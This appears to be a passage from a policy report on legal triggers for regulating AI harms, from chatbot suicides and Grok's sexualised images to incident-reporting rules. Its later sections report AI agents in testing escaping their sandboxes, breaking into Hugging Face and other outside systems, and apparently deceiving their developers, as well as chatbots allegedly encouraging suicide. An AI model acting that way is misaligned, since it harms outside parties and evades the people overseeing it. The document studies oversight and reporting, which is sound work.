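Two of the law's triggers are weak. The extra duties towards children depend on whether the operator knows a user is a child, so a company that never checks ages has fewer duties. From July 2027, operators must also report how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year, but a chatbot that is bad at recognising suicidal users will issue few referrals and look safe.

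An earlier version of the bill would have produced better evidence. According to a California State Assembly analysis, it required operators to count how often users or chatbots brought up suicidal thoughts and to pay for regular outside audits. The enacted law requires neither. A count of cases where the chatbot raised the subject would be much closer to a measure of harm than a count of helpline notices.

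Character.AI changed its product before the law took effect. In October 2025 it announced that it would ban under-18s from open-ended chats (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). Lawyers for the families worried about how children who had become dependent on the chatbots would cope with suddenly losing them. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle several of the lawsuits without admitting liability, so those cases will not establish whether the chatbots caused the deaths.

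### Consumer law as a trigger

On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts. They mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims about harmful products (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The alleged harms include encouraging suicide, violence and delusions, and giving dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice.

OpenAI replied that ChatGPT already has protections for children and that teenagers use it for under 15 minutes a day on average (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The average does not show the few heavy users who are likely to be in danger.

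The eight states suing OpenAI are following an approach that worked against Meta. A New Mexico jury found that Meta misled the public about children's safety, and the case has cost the company $942 million in penalties and other relief, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

Deception law is suited to scattered harms because it doesn't require a minimum number of deaths. But it applies only when a company's product doesn't match its promises, so a company that promised nothing could do the same damage without deceiving anyone.

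The FTC can also act against "unfair" practices, meaning those that cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Under its 1980 policy statement on unfairness, a small harm to a large number of people can count as substantial. American law therefore had a trigger for accumulated harm long before today's chatbots. The test already takes benefits to other users into account, and the main difficulty in applying it is proving the injury.

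On the day the states sued, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. They ask for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to *Scoop* (Curi, 2026). Chatbot deaths were probably not the main reason, since AI models had recently broken into outside computer systems. But *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the best-known break-in that July, so that disclosure cannot have started it.

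The states' consumer lawsuits over chatbot conversations with teenagers could also lead to limits on frontier research. *Eight States Sue OpenAI* cites a Reuters report that the states want courts to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values.

The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 coordinated private lawsuits against OpenAI at the start of December. In the Raine case, the parents allege that ChatGPT discouraged their son from confiding in his family and gave him information about suicide methods. OpenAI responds that he had been suicidal for years and that ChatGPT told him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be true, because a chatbot that repeatedly recommends help can still do serious harm in other replies.

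The newer AI laws barely applied to these cases. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, but separate suicides do not meet its definition of a catastrophe. The EU AI Act has a notice requirement for chatbots and bans systems that exploit people's age or disability to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. That ban might cover an extreme companion chatbot.

### When should a company call the police?

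OpenAI's own trigger for reporting dangerous users failed in Canada. Eight people died in a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account months earlier over scenarios of gun violence, and about a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the authorities. Its leaders decided the activity did not meet their threshold of a credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm. OpenAI changed its guidelines after the shooting, and British Columbia sued it in September.

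In hindsight the threshold was too high for this user, but a much lower one would produce far more false alarms. Suppose 800 of 800 million users are planning an attack, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. It would flag 720 attackers and about 800,000 innocent people, or roughly 1,100 false alarms for each real case. Police could not investigate them all, and people with violent thoughts might stop talking about them. But the Tumbler Ridge account was a stronger warning than an automatic flag, because employees had already reviewed it and some saw a risk of real violence. A regulator could reasonably set a lower threshold for accounts that trained staff have reviewed.

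### Grok and the undressed photographs

By June 2019, the public could use an app called DeepNude to make fake nudes from ordinary photographs. Press attention that month led its maker to withdraw it within days, but similar tools continued to spread. In late December 2025, the social network X made it easy to edit posted pictures with Grok, a chatbot made by X's parent company, xAI. Users asked Grok to put women and children in bikinis or transparent clothes, and it posted many of the results publicly.

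| Date in 2026 | Action | Main legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | French ministers report images to prosecutors | Criminal law |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily block Grok | National rules on online content |
| 12 January | Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, investigates X | Online Safety Act 2023 |
| 14 January | California's attorney general investigates xAI | State law |
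| 26 January | European Commission investigates X | Digital Services Act |

Elon Musk, who controls both companies, had restricted Grok's image tools by 9 January, as Nolan also reported. The following week, X announced broader limits on editing pictures of real people.

The early responses did not depend on a count of victims, because journalists and victims had already found enough clear examples to start an investigation. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published the best-known estimate on 22 January, after most of these actions. It extrapolated from a sample to about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children, but did not establish how many of the images altered a real person's photograph without consent.

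Officials had advantages here that they lacked with chatbots. Anyone could see the images, whereas conversations with a chatbot are private. The image itself was the harm, so nobody had to work out what the victim would have done without it. Ofcom and the Commission already supervised X under laws that require large platforms to assess and reduce risks. The Commission asked, among other things, whether X had assessed the risks before adding Grok's features. The National Coal Board lost a court case in 1949 over a similar failure to consider a precaution at all.

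This speed is less impressive when measured from 2019, because legislators had spent years responding to earlier deepfakes and some of their new laws had not fully taken effect. In June 2025, Britain's Parliament passed a law making it an offence to create intimate images of adults without consent, but the government did not bring the offence into force until February 2026. In the United States, the Take It Down Act gave platforms until May 2026 to set up a system for removing reported intimate images within 48 hours.

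Ofcom could investigate images on X under Britain's online safety law. But it said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app, because of how the law treats chatbots.

The AI-specific laws did little in January. SB 53 does not cover humiliation or sexual abuse. The EU AI Act did not expressly ban undressing tools, and its labelling duty for deepfakes had not started. A label would have done little for the victims anyway, since a fake nude can humiliate someone even if everyone knows it is fake. The EU's later bans took effect on 2 December, about 11 months after the images spread.

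### What OpenAI's figures count

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives rare estimates of the share of weekly users whose conversations contain warning signs that they might be at risk. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025).

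| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so the rows do not add up to a total. OpenAI also warns that its detection system flags some conversations by mistake, which matters a great deal because the conversations it looks for are so rare.

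These figures count people whose conversations contain signs of distress, not people ChatGPT harmed. Many of them would have been suicidal anyway, and some may have turned to ChatGPT because they had nobody else to talk to. About nine in 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would die by suicide each year even if it had no effect on them.

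To estimate the harm, researchers would need to compare similar people who did and did not use the chatbot, or who used different versions of it. OpenAI could come closest by comparing versions before and after its own updates. It estimates that its October 2025 update cut by 65% the replies about suicide and self-harm that fell short of its standards. If OpenAI had given the update to a random half of users first, researchers could in principle have compared outcomes in the two groups. They would have needed health records, strict privacy protections and a very large sample.

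Even the quality of a reply is hard to measure. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. A rule requiring 95% of replies to be safe would therefore lead to constant disputes about the ratings, at least until the raters agreed on clearer standards.

### Three doctrines applied to one chatbot

To compare de minimis, ALARP and precaution, suppose a chatbot has 800 million users and 1.2 million of them discuss suicidal plans each week. If each person does so in about six weeks of the year, roughly 10 million people do so annually. Suppose also that the chatbot replies badly to 5% of them and one in 1,000 of those people dies as a result, causing 500 deaths a year. It replies well to the other 9.5 million and saves one in 10,000 of them, or 950 lives.

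All the rates after the first are invented, and the true number of deaths could be far higher or lower. The table compares the 500 deaths with benchmarks from earlier safety rules.

| Measure of risk | Chatbot | Benchmark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average user, per year | 1 in 1.6 million | 1 in a million: Britain's "broadly acceptable" level | Below |
| Average user, over 70 years | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in a million: common American limit for carcinogens | 44 times higher |
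| User who discusses suicidal plans, per year | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 10,000: Britain's upper limit for the public | Tolerable if ALARP |
| All users, per year | 500 deaths | 3 cancers: coke plants the EPA proposed to control in 1988 | Far higher |

A regulator who applied a yearly de minimis limit to the average user would not act. The same regulator would act if they used a lifetime limit or looked at the total across all users, for the reason Lundgren and Stefánsson gave about risks spread over many towns. The figure for people who discuss suicidal plans is probably the most useful, because safeguards can be aimed at them. A de minimis test also leaves out the 950 lives saved, because it measures only the size of the risk.

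ALARP can be applied only to a specific safeguard. Suppose an update like OpenAI's cuts bad replies by 65%, deaths fall in proportion, and the work costs £50 million a year. The update would prevent 325 of the assumed 500 deaths a year, a benefit of about £434 million at the British regulator's 2003 value of £1,336,800 per death. The company would have to make the update even if it could refuse whenever costs exceeded benefits. With a disproportion factor of 3, it could refuse only if costs were more than three times the benefits, which would mean the assumed number of deaths was more than 26 times too high.

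A second possible safeguard is to end every conversation about suicide and display a helpline number. If this prevented all 500 deaths but also lost all 950 lives the chatbot would have saved, the net result would be 450 more deaths. An analyst applying ALARP carelessly could still conclude that the safeguard was required, because the lives lost would be worth about £1.27 billion and the lives saved about £668 million, a ratio of 1.9, which is below a disproportion factor of 3. Analysts should therefore subtract the lives a safeguard loses from the lives it saves before they apply the factor, and use the factor only for money and effort. Ending these conversations would then not count as a safety measure.

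The precautionary sequence in European food law depends on the evidence instead. Officials would first have to identify a possible harm. They have transcripts from several deaths and a plausible mechanism, which is that chatbots tend to agree with users. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* also describes replies that go against the company's safeguards and its efforts to keep those safeguards reliable in long conversations. The fear therefore passes the test from the case about antibiotics in animal feed, that a risk must not be "purely hypothetical", although nobody knows how many deaths chatbots cause.

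That would be enough evidence for a provisional measure, at least by August 2025, when the Raine lawsuit became public. But the measure must be proportionate. Officials could reasonably require crisis referrals and extra checks on very long conversations, then review the results after a year. Under the assumptions above, they could not justify a ban on discussing suicide, however strong the evidence of harm became, because the ban would cause more deaths than it prevented.

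The rule p > F / (F + M) leads to a similar conclusion. A crisis notice is a minor annoyance to someone who does not need it, so F is small and weak evidence is enough. Cutting a lonely teenager off from a chatbot could do real damage if the chatbot was helping, so F is much larger. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors therefore needed better evidence than a crisis notice does, and the company should have studied what happened to the children who lost access.

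Under ALARP, a regulator can require a cheap safeguard based on a rough estimate of deaths, but the company and the regulator will disagree about that estimate when a safeguard is expensive. Precaution avoids that dispute at first, but under either doctrine regulators need better data on users' outcomes than SB 243's count of referrals will provide. The FTC could have asked for such data in 2025, when it demanded to know how seven companies measured harm before and after release.

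## July to December 2026: AI agents break into outside systems and the reporting rules are tested

In July 2026, OpenAI announced that models it was testing had left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic, Meta and Google later disclosed similar break-ins by their own models. Nobody appears to have been hurt, but the events tested new laws that require developers to report dangerous incidents.

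Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said no human had directed the first of these break-ins, which made them unlike any cyber threat the office usually dealt with. He told legislators at a hearing on 10 August that the state knew about the break-ins only because the companies had chosen to disclose them (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026, hearing transcript).

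### What California counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 gives developers of frontier models 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. An incident qualifies if it meets any one of the definition's four parts. The table shows how the definition, as published by AGORA, applies to the Hugging Face break-in.

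| What happens | What else the law requires | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or takes a frontier model's weights without permission | Death or bodily injury | No known injury |
| A catastrophic risk comes true | Resulting harm, on the scale of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Nowhere near |
| The developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | Arguable loss of control, but no known injury |
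| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | "Materially increased catastrophic risk", outside an evaluation designed to elicit the deception | Debatable |

Snow told the hearing that the OpenAI case did not meet the threshold, but did not go through the definition. The first three parts are easy to rule out because each requires harm that did not occur. The threshold for loss of control is lower than the hearing suggested. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan described it using the casualty and damage figures for catastrophic risk, but one injury is enough. If the break-in had disrupted a hospital's computers and a patient had been injured as a result, OpenAI would probably have had to report it.

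Bauer-Kahan's broader complaint still holds. She said the law left "gaping holes", because a cyberattack could be very serious without causing $1 billion in damage.

The deception part is the only one that does not require actual harm. It is also the only part that excludes evaluations, and it excludes only those designed to make a model deceive its developer. In July, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That reads the exclusion too broadly, because OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack.

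The San Francisco news site Mission Local says that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later described deceptive behaviour by some of the agents, so the exclusion may not have applied. The case for a report would then have depended on whether the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company could reasonably argue that it didn't, since the agents were trying to do well on a test, while a regulator could reasonably disagree because the agents had attacked a company unconnected with the test.

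SB 53 leaves the first judgment on such questions to the developer. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) warned that the state had no systematic way to verify compliance and would have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The California State Assembly's briefing for the hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), listed only incidents that cause death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and left out the deception provision, which was the most likely to apply.

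The bill originally covered more incidents. Its author, Scott Wiener, said in a California State Senate press release that developers would have to report critical incidents such as major cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. In September 2025, a California State Assembly analysis recorded amendments that limited some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". That change helped to shift the reporting system from giving early warning of harm towards recording harm that had already happened.

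### Should every cyber incident be reportable?

The Office of Emergency Services defended the law by telling Mission Local that it "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is sensible up to a point, since the state's emergency office does not need to know when an employee of an AI company clicks on a phishing link.

But a rule could cover break-ins by a developer's own models without covering every phishing email. Anthropic's experience suggests that such a rule would not flood the office with reports. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told the hearing that the company had reviewed about 141,000 test records and found three break-ins. Reviewing the records took work, but reporting three incidents would have taken very little. Anthropic did this review only after OpenAI's announcement, so OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic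 to find three more cases.

Guru added that one of the models involved was not a frontier model. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents involving less powerful models but does not require them to. She suggested that legislators consider whether the law's training-compute threshold was too high.

Bauer-Kahan thought the companies' voluntary disclosures were probably more useful than anything SB 53 would have produced. She may be right about the amount of detail. The reporting form requires only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model, whereas OpenAI published a technical report and let outside investigators in.

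But a company that discloses voluntarily also decides what to leave out. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited the investigation by METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to events over 18 days in June and July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded, which are among the first things a regulator would want to know.

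Snow said the office was still evaluating the thresholds and would work with the legislature if they needed to change. Its staff had briefed developers on their duties. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the OpenAI case.

### Faster deadlines in New York and Illinois

From the start of 2027, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. But *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that both laws use essentially the same definition of a reportable incident as California, and that no break-in had clearly met it by the end of November. The shorter deadline would therefore probably have made no difference for the incidents known so far.

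An Australian case shows why prompt reporting matters. After OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, it waited a month to tell the government, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. During that month, the people running the portal could not look for damage or fix the weakness unless they found the breach themselves.

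OpenAI apologised and admitted it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish an internal investigation. A company may know little after three days, but that is a poor reason for saying nothing, since SB 53 already lets developers amend a report when they learn more.

The month's delay was about ten times the 72-hour limit, but the new state laws would not have fixed the problem even if they had been in force, because the breach did not clearly meet their definition and their reports go to state officials, not to the owner of the system. Hugging Face was in a similar position in July. It detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI traced the attack to OpenAI's own tests. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

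Fischer and Presta found no federal law that clearly requires American companies to report break-ins by their models. The main computer crime statute is little help because prosecutors must prove that someone accessed a computer intentionally, which is hard when an AI agent chose the target and no employee knew about it.

### What the EU counts as a serious incident

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four results:

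1. A person dies or suffers serious harm to their health.
2. Critical infrastructure suffers serious and irreversible disruption.
3. Someone breaches EU laws that protect fundamental rights.
4. Property or the environment suffers serious harm.

This definition covers far more intermediate harm than California's because it has no minimum number of victims and includes violations of rights. A single suicide that a chatbot contributed to could qualify.

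The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident, like most of California's, requires harm to have happened. Fischer and Presta write that it arguably would not cover the Hugging Face break-in. The European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, which would make the break-in reportable, but the guidance is not binding. Bastians and Herbosch conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

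The deadlines come from the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show they comply with the Act. OpenAI has signed the whole code, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The table compares the rules.

| Rule | Deadline | Does it require actual harm? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life or of serious injury | Yes, except for some deception by a model |
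| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | 72 hours | Essentially the same as California |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | 5 days for a cybersecurity breach | Not necessarily |
| EU Code of Practice | 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | Yes |

The Next Web points out that these European deadlines leave it unclear whether, and when, a developer must report unintended model behavior that causes no concrete damage.

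### Does the AI Act apply to a model in testing?

Even a serious incident may fall outside the Act. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and the July break-ins happened during tests.

Several lawyers and analysts think this exemption is decisive. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in was the most consequential AI security incident to date but probably did not have to be reported. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, holds that the Act clearly does not apply to development and testing, according to a Taiwanese news report (黃, 2026, *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家*). OpenAI has said the model mainly responsible was an internal research model it never released.

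On the other side, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade body for small technology firms, stresses that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, has been released and is available in Europe. Its developer therefore has duties under the Act. 黃 also reports that an unnamed Commission official accepted that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but said it could do so once a model escaped and affected the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU.

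The argument about GPT-5.6 Sol is stronger because it does not require an exception to the exemption, but it would not apply to an incident that involved only unreleased models, which are often the most capable. The official's argument fits the likely purpose of the exemption, since research that stays in a laboratory rarely harms outsiders, but Article 2(8) has no wording that ends the exemption when a model gets out. The article excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but this probably does not support the official's argument, because the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose.

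A law that applies only after release would not cover accidents during testing, when a developer has deliberately removed some of its protections. OpenAI's John Lindsay told the California hearing that the company had run its tests with reduced safeguards, which it considered necessary to measure what the models could do.

### What OpenAI reported in Europe

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office but did not formally report another incident involving RubyGems, an online software registry. In September, independent researchers said that OpenAI agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a newly discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the claim about the flaw.

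A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* suggests that the company may be interpreting the duty to report fairly narrowly. If OpenAI's account is right, nobody suffered serious harm and the Act probably did not require a report. But the researchers and OpenAI disagree about what the agents did, and a formal report would help a regulator settle that.

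Accounts conflict over whether OpenAI reported a third case, in which its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and left about 18,000 posts. The Next Web says Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report but would not say when. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the case. The filing date matters because the incident took place in the spring and the Act requires reports without undue delay.

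Outside researchers revealed both the RubyGems and wiki cases. A developer can report only what it notices, so even a well-drafted reporting duty would have missed some of these incidents unless it also required the developer to look for them. American law on toxic chemicals had the same weakness.

### The AI Office starts to enforce the Act

On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can inspect models, demand technical records, question staff and order changes, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

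The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of the most powerful models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

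OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). By 24 November, each company had answered two rounds of questions. The second round covered how many incidents had occurred, how many had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. Regnier declined to make the number of incidents public.

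These requests did not depend on whether an incident was "serious", so the AI Office could ask about every incident without first settling the dispute over the definition. This is a much lower trigger than the one for the reporting duty, and the requests produced the count of incidents that California's law did not. The companies also have a reason to answer properly, because the Commission can fine them for supplying incomplete information.

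On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. The Commission responded that it had only requested information and was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It has not found that either company broke the law.

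Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could treat the break-ins as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission would then not have to prove that a serious incident had occurred, but it would still have to overcome the research exemption, probably by arguing that a company selling powerful models in Europe must also consider the risks of developing them. If a court rejected that argument, the Act would barely regulate a model before its release, however much damage the model did during testing.

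### Calls to strengthen California's law

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but on 21 August it asked California to strengthen the law. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wanted developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. The company also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

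OpenAI would define these incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information. The word "could" is an improvement, because an incident would count even if nobody had been hurt. The definition would probably cover the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's best-known incident. But it requires a threat to confidential information as well as to security, so it may leave out two of the company's other incidents. It might not cover the takeover of a dormant public wiki, and it would not cover the RubyGems case if OpenAI's account of that case is correct.

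Wiener argued that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would have required a report within 72 hours of any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Such incidents included a model acting on its own rather than at a user's request.

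The bill's text supports Wiener, since it did not require anyone to be hurt. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the break-in demonstrably raised the risk of such a large disaster. SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Mission Local that audits and duties to take further precautions could have helped prevent these incidents. That is possible, but an auditor who visits once a year could easily miss a problem that develops over a few weeks.

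Wiener's view of SB 53 seems to have changed over the summer. In July he told KQED that he still considered it a strong law but that the work was not finished.

Newsom's office dismissed the criticism. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the governor had signed SB 53 after vetoing SB 1047, and that the newer law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly because it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, which he thought could give the public false confidence. Anthropic's incident with a less powerful model gives that objection some support, but SB 53 has the same limitation.

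SB 53's yearly review of its scope does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident. The state could therefore extend the law to many more models and still receive no report of a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. To require such reports, the legislature would have to amend the definition.

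## 2025 to 2026: Proposals for near-miss reporting and stepped responses

California would probably have received a report of the Hugging Face break-in if its law covered near misses, meaning events that could have caused harm but did not. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would require developers to report near misses. Most borrow from aviation and medicine, where regulators have collected such reports for decades.

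### How aviation and medicine learn from reports

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood their clearance to approach the airport. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System soon afterwards. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report what went wrong, and why they think it happened, to the space agency NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes the names, looks for hazards and alerts people who can fix them. Except in cases of crimes or accidents, the FAA generally cannot use a report to punish the person who wrote it. In these cases it also waives penalties for most accidental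 violations if that person reported them within ten days.

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared incident reporting in nine American industries. The aviation system had received more than 2 million reports by 2023, but an attempt to copy it for railways failed. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought the scheme was ineffective. NASA ran both schemes and both were confidential, so the design alone does not guarantee that companies will take part.

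Medicine relies more on mandatory reporting. Manufacturers must report problems to MedWatch, the FDA's reporting system, while reporting is voluntary for patients and doctors. In one analysis cited by Wei and Heim, 90% of reports came from medical device manufacturers that were required to file them. A typical report describes the patient, the product, the problem and the outcome.

These reports cannot show how common a side effect is, because nobody knows how many cases go unreported. Analysts instead check whether one product has an unusually large share of one kind of report. A standard measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

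PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

The letters refer to the cells of this table, which uses invented figures.

| | Liver injury | Everything else | Share that are liver injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports about the new drug | 30 (a) | 970 (b) | 3% |
| Reports about all other drugs | 100 (c) | 9,900 (d) | 1% |

The ratio here is 3. A common rule flags a drug if it has at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-squared score (a test of whether chance could explain the difference) of at least 4. This drug's chi-squared score is about 31, so an analyst would look into it.

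A signal like this can lead to quick action. American doctors began giving infants RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea, in 1998. By July 1999 a national reporting system had received 15 reports of vaccinated infants with a dangerous bowel blockage. Health officials did not yet have a reliable estimate of the risk, but they advised doctors to stop using the vaccine while they investigated. Early studies supported the link, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine that October. Later estimates put the risk at roughly one extra case per 10,000 infants.

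### Do small accidents predict large ones?

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. In 1969 Frank Bird analysed about 1.75 million accidents and calculated that there were 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near misses for every serious injury. Many safety managers concluded that reducing small accidents would reduce large ones in proportion.

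The safety engineer Fred Manuele pointed out that nobody could find Heinrich's original records, and that Heinrich had changed his description of the data between editions of his book. In a later edition, the 330 accidents were all of the same kind and happened to the same person. A ratio like that might be informative about falls from ladders, but it gives no basis for using the number of falls to predict explosions.

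In 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. An independent panel found that the company had treated its improving injury rate as a sign that its industrial processes were safe. Measures that reduce injuries, such as gloves and handrails, do not stop a tower from overfilling with fuel.

Near misses are much more informative when they share a cause with the disaster. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators who misread their instruments cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at only 9% power and escaped serious damage. Eighteen months later, a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. Operators there made the same mistake with the reactor near full power, and part of the core melted.

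Wei and Heim cite an estimate from healthcare that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. An AI regulator should not use such a figure to forecast disasters. A single harmless escape from a test environment may be much better evidence about whether an agent will attack another company's computers than a thousand rude chatbot replies.

### What the proposals would change

Wei and Heim argue that a single reporting system rarely does well at both helping people learn from failures and holding companies responsible for them, because fear of a fine discourages people from volunteering information. They therefore suggest separate systems, with mandatory reports for serious harm and voluntary ones for much of the rest. They doubt that AI can simply adopt the aviation model, because AI companies compete fiercely, their staff have almost no unions to help run such schemes, and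 the harms cross many industries.

The research organisation GovAI would make more of the reporting compulsory. Its September 2026 paper, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, makes seven recommendations. Developers would have to preserve specified data and report near misses, including those during training, evaluation and internal use. Regulators would require more reliable ways to trace an action to the agent responsible. Independent investigators would examine serious cases. Developers would then have to plan fixes, and someone would check that they made them and share the lessons across the industry. GovAI would also pilot a "safe harbor" to protect companies that report early and candidly.

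These recommendations would have made a real difference in the Hugging Face case, in which OpenAI set the limits of the outside investigation. They would do less for harm that builds up slowly. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, designed a framework that handles both. It sorts incidents into those that need an international response, those that merit an alert, and those that need neither. Its eight criteria are:

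1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Does an exclusion apply, for example for military use?
3. Is it so dangerous that nobody should wait for harm, such as help with a biological weapon or the theft of a model's weights?
4. Does it share a cause with earlier incidents, so that they should count as one?
5. What kind of harm occurred, and how severe was it?
6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
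7. Could permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

The third criterion copies the World Health Organization's rules, under which a single case of smallpox triggers a notification. The fourth resembles European financial rules that require firms to combine computer failures that share a cause.

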